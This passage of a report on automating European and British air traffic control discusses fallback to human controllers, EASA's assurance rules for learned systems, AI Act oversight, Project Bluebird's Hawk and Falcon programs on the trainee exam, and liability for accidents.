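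In a staged fallback, the software returns work to the controller in portions, for example one conflict at a time with both aircraft together, as Diedrich recommends. This suits a storm that the software detects in advance, but not a software crash, because no software remains to manage the stages. The safeguard against a crash has to be in place beforehand. If a digital controller gives only instructions that would keep every aircraft apart for the next ten minutes with no further action, the human has ten minutes to take over instead of two or three. EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype works on a similar principle at night, but in a busy sector this approach would reduce capacity.

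The most dependable safeguard is to limit traffic to what the fallback can handle. If one controller must be able to take over all the traffic at any moment, the example sector can accept 32 flights an hour, and the digital controller reduces the workload but adds no capacity. If simulator tests showed that one controller can manage a 20% overload for as long as neighbouring sectors need to slow the flow, the limit would be 38. Reaching 50 would require either a rested second controller close by and a quick way to split the sector, or separate software with different logic and different data. The added capacity would have to repay the cost of either option.

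### What the Master Plan leaves open

In the European roadmap, returning to a lower level of automation is an ordinary part of operations. The SESAR Joint Undertaking writes that when a level 4 system detects that it risks going outside the conditions it was designed for, it "suggests moving back to level 3 or lower". The Joint Undertaking also expects the automation to manage both normal and abnormal situations.

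The roadmap does not explain what the software does when a controller declines its suggestion. It also does not describe a system that stops without detecting that anything is wrong, or one that shuts down as abruptly as the British flight-plan software did. It mentions controllers keeping the appropriate skills but does not specify how much manual practice they need.

It also gives no traffic limit for the lower levels. A sector filled to its level 4 capacity will hold the same number of aircraft a second after it drops to level 3, or to level 0. Providers could solve this by setting declared capacity according to the lowest level they might have to fall back to, but they would then give up extra capacity, which is one of the main reasons for going to level 4.

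## How learned systems are tested and approved

In Europe, a provider that wants to change its controllers' software must assess the safety of the change and get its supervisory authority to approve it. Both sides know what evidence to expect for ordinary software, but EASA is still working out what to require for learned systems. It published its first guidance in 2021, and its rules for them are still proposals. Meanwhile, researchers in Britain have tested two experimental control programs on the exam that trainee controllers take.

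### Why tracing requirements to code is not enough

Developers of ordinary safety software start from written requirements, such as "alert the controller if two predicted paths come within 5 miles and 1,000 feet of each other". They write code for each requirement and record which code and tests belong to it. Code that traces back to no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for. The structure of the code also reduces the number of tests needed. A program that compares a distance with 5 miles treats 4.2 and 4.8 the same way, so testers need to try only a few values, mostly close to 5.

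A neural network also runs on code, but that code only multiplies and adds, and it is the same whether the network's advice is good or bad. The network's behaviour comes from its fitted numbers, and nobody can trace each number to a requirement. Testing a few values is not enough either, because a network that responds correctly at 4.2 and 4.8 miles may still respond wrongly at 4.5.

The safety assessment of a learned model also needs an error rate for the model itself, because the model produces some wrong outputs even when it works exactly as its developers built it. In a conventional assessment, assessors give a probability of random failure to hardware but not to software, and rely on careful development to remove software errors.

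In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, EASA proposes *learning assurance* to fill the gap. This is a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data not used in training. The agency's overall standard is that a learned system should carry no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

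### EASA's steps for a conflict-resolution aid

Suppose a provider wants a network that proposes one turn for each predicted conflict in an en-route sector. Developers train it on recorded conflicts and the controllers' solutions. The controller approves each turn and the software sends it, so the system is level 2A on EASA's scale. The applicant assigns this level once, based on the system's highest capability. If the system could also act alone at night, with a person stepping in only when alerted, it would count as level 3A at all times.

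The applicant first defines the *operating scope*, the conditions in which the aid may be used. The scope might be limited to traffic between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, with no thunderstorms and at most 20 aircraft in the sector. One limit can depend on another, so the aid might accept 20 aircraft in steady cruise but only 12 if several are climbing. EASA asks for a scope for the whole system and a more detailed, possibly narrower one for the learned part. In a storm, for instance, ordinary code could keep detecting conflicts while the network stopped proposing turns.

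The *data* have to cover this scope. If only 50 of 10,000 recorded conflicts happened in strong winds, the network will have learned little about strong winds. The applicant must also document the data's origin, accuracy and labelling. Labels are a weak point for this aid, because radar records show that a controller turned an aircraft but not why. If the developers label a shortcut as the solution to a conflict, they train the network on an incorrect example.

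The applicant then divides the data into three independent sets, one for training the network, one for comparing versions during development and one for the final test. Dividing individual radar pictures at random would not keep the sets independent, because two pictures of the same conflict taken six seconds apart are nearly identical. Keeping all the pictures from one day in the same set would be safer.

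During *training*, developers have to avoid a model that is too simple to capture the controllers' solutions, or one that fits the training records so closely that it fails on new ones. The model is frozen at approval, so the aid cannot keep learning from the controllers who use it. A provider that retrained it on last year's traffic would have to assess the retraining as a new change.

Verification uses the third data set and also checks robustness. A tester might shift an aircraft's position by 0.4 miles, about the size of a radar error at long range, and see whether the proposed turn changes from right to left. If the aid proposes no unsafe turn in 3,000 test conflicts, the applicant can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its proposals are unsafe. The developers then build the trained model into the operational software and verify it again there. Engineers usually draw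 development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning and calls the result a W-shaped process.

The kind of explanation needed depends on who will use it. Controllers need understandable information at the right moment, which for this aid might be the turn and the distance it will leave between the aircraft. The experienced controllers in the ARTIMATION trial wanted little more than that. Developers, authorities and accident investigators need much more detail about how the model reached its output.

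Monitoring continues for as long as the aid is in service. The software has to detect inputs from outside its scope and record data for safety monitoring and investigators. The provider watches for drift, which could set in when airlines introduce a new aircraft type or planners move a route. EASA also expects the applicant to assess the risk that users lose their skills, provide practice, and check that the practice works. The checks would be stricter at level 2B, where the software takes some decisions itself, than at 2A. EASA doesn't set a number of practice hours, so its guidance here goes only a little further than the European roadmap, which mentions keeping controllers' skills.

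### A limit on critical functions

Air traffic software has an assurance level from 1, the most demanding, to 4, depending on how much harm a failure could do. For now, EASA accepts learned components trained on labelled examples only at levels 3 and 4, because it has little experience with the methods and cannot yet get some of the evidence it would want for critical functions. It accepts models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level 4.

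This limit may matter more to air traffic control than any of the steps. A learned aid that helps a controller notice something might stay within the limit, but a learned digital controller that instructs aircraft to turn probably would not, because a wrong instruction can cause a loss of separation within minutes.

The 2024 issue also leaves out reinforcement learning, the method behind the Bluebird policy and the diffusion-based one. Its worked examples for air traffic management are a learned prediction of climb and descent rates and a tool for spacing aircraft on final approach. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 presentation by Soudain, the head of the agency's AI programme, lists conflict detection and resolution among the concrete uses of AI in aviation, but developers of such tools have no comparable example to follow.

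### Where the rules stand

EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from written knowledge) and level 3. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA still called it a proposed issue (EASA, 2026).

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post from June 2026, summarises its opening chapters. One new idea is a "net safety benefit", which would let EASA lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations demonstrably safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. This could help a good conflict aid, but the developer would need convincing evidence of the benefit, and the experiments on controllers and automation have so far produced little. Another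 idea is to let systems gather experience in "shadow operations".

Concept papers are non-binding guidance. Binding rules are to come from a separate process, which began on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a draft of general specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second draft in 2026 to apply these specifications to each branch of aviation, including air traffic management. The agency's September list of recent work includes only the first draft.

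Some in the industry want stricter limits than EASA does. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. A strict reading of this would exclude most neural networks from safety-related work. EASA would accept some opacity if the system has a narrow scope and is tested more.

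### Human oversight when the software decides

The EU's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14, on human oversight, is the most relevant to the plans for 2045. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which includes noticing anomalies, staying aware of automation bias, overriding the output and stopping the system. The means of oversight should fit the system's risk and autonomy.

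Levels 1 and 2 fit this fairly easily in theory, because a person can intervene in everything the software does. At level 3A, which European planners have matched to their 2045 goal, the person steps in when the software raises an alert. Someone who waits for alerts cannot notice an anomaly that the software has missed, and at level 3B there is nobody to notice one.

The blog post describes two solutions to the third issue. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only after an alert, while in *delegated oversight*, an independent system monitors the software in place of a person. Remote oversight seems defensible for simple traffic at night if the alerts do not depend on the same data and logic as the software they check. The British flight-plan failure of 2023 showed that a backup helps little when it has the same fault as the main system. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with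 a law that requires human oversight, unless a person at least supervises the monitoring system.

The legal text may also change. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes amending both the AI Act and the aviation law to simplify how the AI rules take effect.

In its September paper, EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks authorities to check whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

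### Hawk and Falcon take the trainees' exam

Project Bluebird's developers looked for a test that already had legal standing. All new NATS trainees take a five-month basic course based on the British regulator's requirements. They control traffic in a fictional sector called Medway, first in about 30 practice exercises and then in unseen exam exercises. Over a year and 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for software and rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator.

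To check the simulator, the researchers replayed instructions that trainees had given in 46 runs of the three exam exercises and compared the resulting flight paths with the college's own. The average sideways error was between 0.17 and 0.26 miles. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 miles would be unlikely to create or remove a conflict. In the worst exercise, about 8% of aircraft exceeded the limits, and they checked those by hand.

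The researchers also tested whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour scenarios, a mix of runs by human trainees and by software. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was far lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so it was clearly not due to chance. But with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could still differ considerably over a particular run. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring software as in scoring trainees.

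In the exam, each program controlled traffic in three 30-minute runs. An instructor watched each run, graded four competencies on a four-step scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and gave each competency a final grade. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. An isolated slip usually doesn't fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors can. The table shows where the assessor found each program satisfactory.

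| Program and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon, which searches for the best plan, did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit levels. Its finely optimised paths looked less like the technique the college teaches. Hawk, which follows written rules taken partly from controllers, scored higher for controlling in the individual runs, but in January three of its aircraft missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not made this aircraft circle to lose the extra height. The developers then revised Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

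Part of the improvement may come from the way Hawk was retested. The paper describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently retook the ones on which its developers had already received detailed reports. EASA insists on an untouched final data set, which guards against this problem. A new set of exercises would show whether Hawk had become better at controlling traffic in general or only in those three exercises.

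### Why a clean record still failed

Hawk kept every pair of aircraft separated, but it failed to ensure separation six times, an average of once every 15 minutes. It issued one unsafe clearance and gave the necessary headings only afterwards.

The 5-degree right turn in the crossing example is the same kind of fault. It leads to no loss of separation in a simulation where pilots respond promptly, but an instructor would still mark it down because the aircraft would come too close if a crew reacted late.

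The college's rule matters at least as much for software as for a trainee. Software keeps track of every pair of aircraft and can recalculate every few seconds, so it could use smaller margins and give more direct routes. But quick recalculation does not help if the radio fails, the crew reacts late or the program itself stops. A human who has to take over from a digital controller depends on the safety of the instructions already given.

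### What 90 minutes can show

Developers learn what to fix from the exam's written reports, but the results are weak evidence about rare events. A program that lost separation on average once every ten hours, which would be intolerable in a real sector, would still have an 86% chance of getting through a 90-minute exam without a loss.

To show with 95% confidence that losses of separation happen less than once in 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without one. A thousand copies of the simulator running at ten times real speed could complete those hours in three. No instructor could watch them all, so the testers would need an automatic measure of whether separation was ensured. Carvell and colleagues hope to develop such measures from the instructors' judgements. The simulation would also include only the weather, faults and pilot errors that its designers had thought of.

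A trainee who passes goes on to further training and then works real traffic under supervision. The college has also seen how people with good exam results perform later, and nobody has that experience with software. The exam for software is also easier in places. The programs send instructions directly to the simulator, so they never have to understand a pilot's voice. The exam also leaves out solving conflicts by agreement with neighbouring sectors and the rules on which altitudes suit eastbound and westbound flights. The FAA's resolution software broke those altitude rules in its trial.

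The researchers also left out communication and human factors, the two of the course's six competencies that matter most for working with a person. Hawk and Falcon controlled their sectors alone, so the results don't show whether a controller could predict what they would do, notice their mistakes or take back control of their aircraft. A test of teamwork would have the program and a controller share one sector, grade them together and stop the program without warning in some runs.

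Neither candidate, Hawk or Falcon, is a learned system, although a learned system could take the exam. Hawk consists of hand-written rules, so ordinary software approval suits it better than learning assurance. Falcon is between a rule-based system and a learned one, because it uses search and optimisation methods, which Soudain's presentation classifies as a form of AI.

The August 2025 grades seem to be the latest. In March 2026, NATS announced two industry awards for Project Bluebird (*Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, 2026). *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes plans for a live shadow trial of a sector, which the project hopes will be the world's first. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned to feed an AI agent real-time aircraft data in 2026.

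In a shadow trial, the program works from live traffic, but its instructions do not reach any aircraft. This safely tests it with real winds and pilots, and with odd requests that a designer might not think of. But once the human controller departs from the program's plan, only a simulation can show how that plan would have turned out.

### Who answers for an accident

Suppose that, at level 2A, the aid proposes the wrong left turn from the earlier example because a broadcast position is lagging. The controller approves the turn, and the aircraft lose separation.

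EASA's concept paper treats accountability at levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. The human keeps full oversight and stays accountable for the operation, so this controller would be accountable for the turn. That is reasonable if the controller had the time and information to check the turn. In the Irish acceptance experiment, controllers decided on each proposal in five or six seconds, and a controller would have seen the lag on the radar display only by looking for it.

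IFATCA, the controllers' federation, asks whether liability should fall on the controller who relied on a system's advice, the developer, or the organisation that introduced the system. It calls for legal clarity as the technology arrives, but does not choose between them. Controllers have an interest in not being blamed for software they did not design.

The FAA and its supplier stress that people make the decisions. Buckendorf, whose company builds the flow-planning tool SMART, told KUNR that traffic managers "are the judge". This describes the workflow accurately, but it also suits the supplier, because it places a human decision between the company's software and any harm.

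European providers can't pass all responsibility to the controller, because EU rules require them to assess the safety of each change to their systems. In the example, an investigator would ask why the provider let the aid depend on broadcast positions without comparing them with radar. The study of liability for Maastricht's ARGOS prototype also predicted that claims would go to the organisation and the manufacturer. A controller may therefore be held accountable at work for a decision while somebody else pays the compensation. The data recording that EASA wants would help settle such cases by showing what data the aid received and whether the situation was within the aid's scope.

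At level 3 the controller may never have seen the instruction, and EASA accepts in its concept paper that transferring authority to software requires new thinking about accountability. In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses of AI, and accountability was among their main concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*. In September 2026 EASA still listed "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" as a question for authorities to ask applicants about advanced automation.
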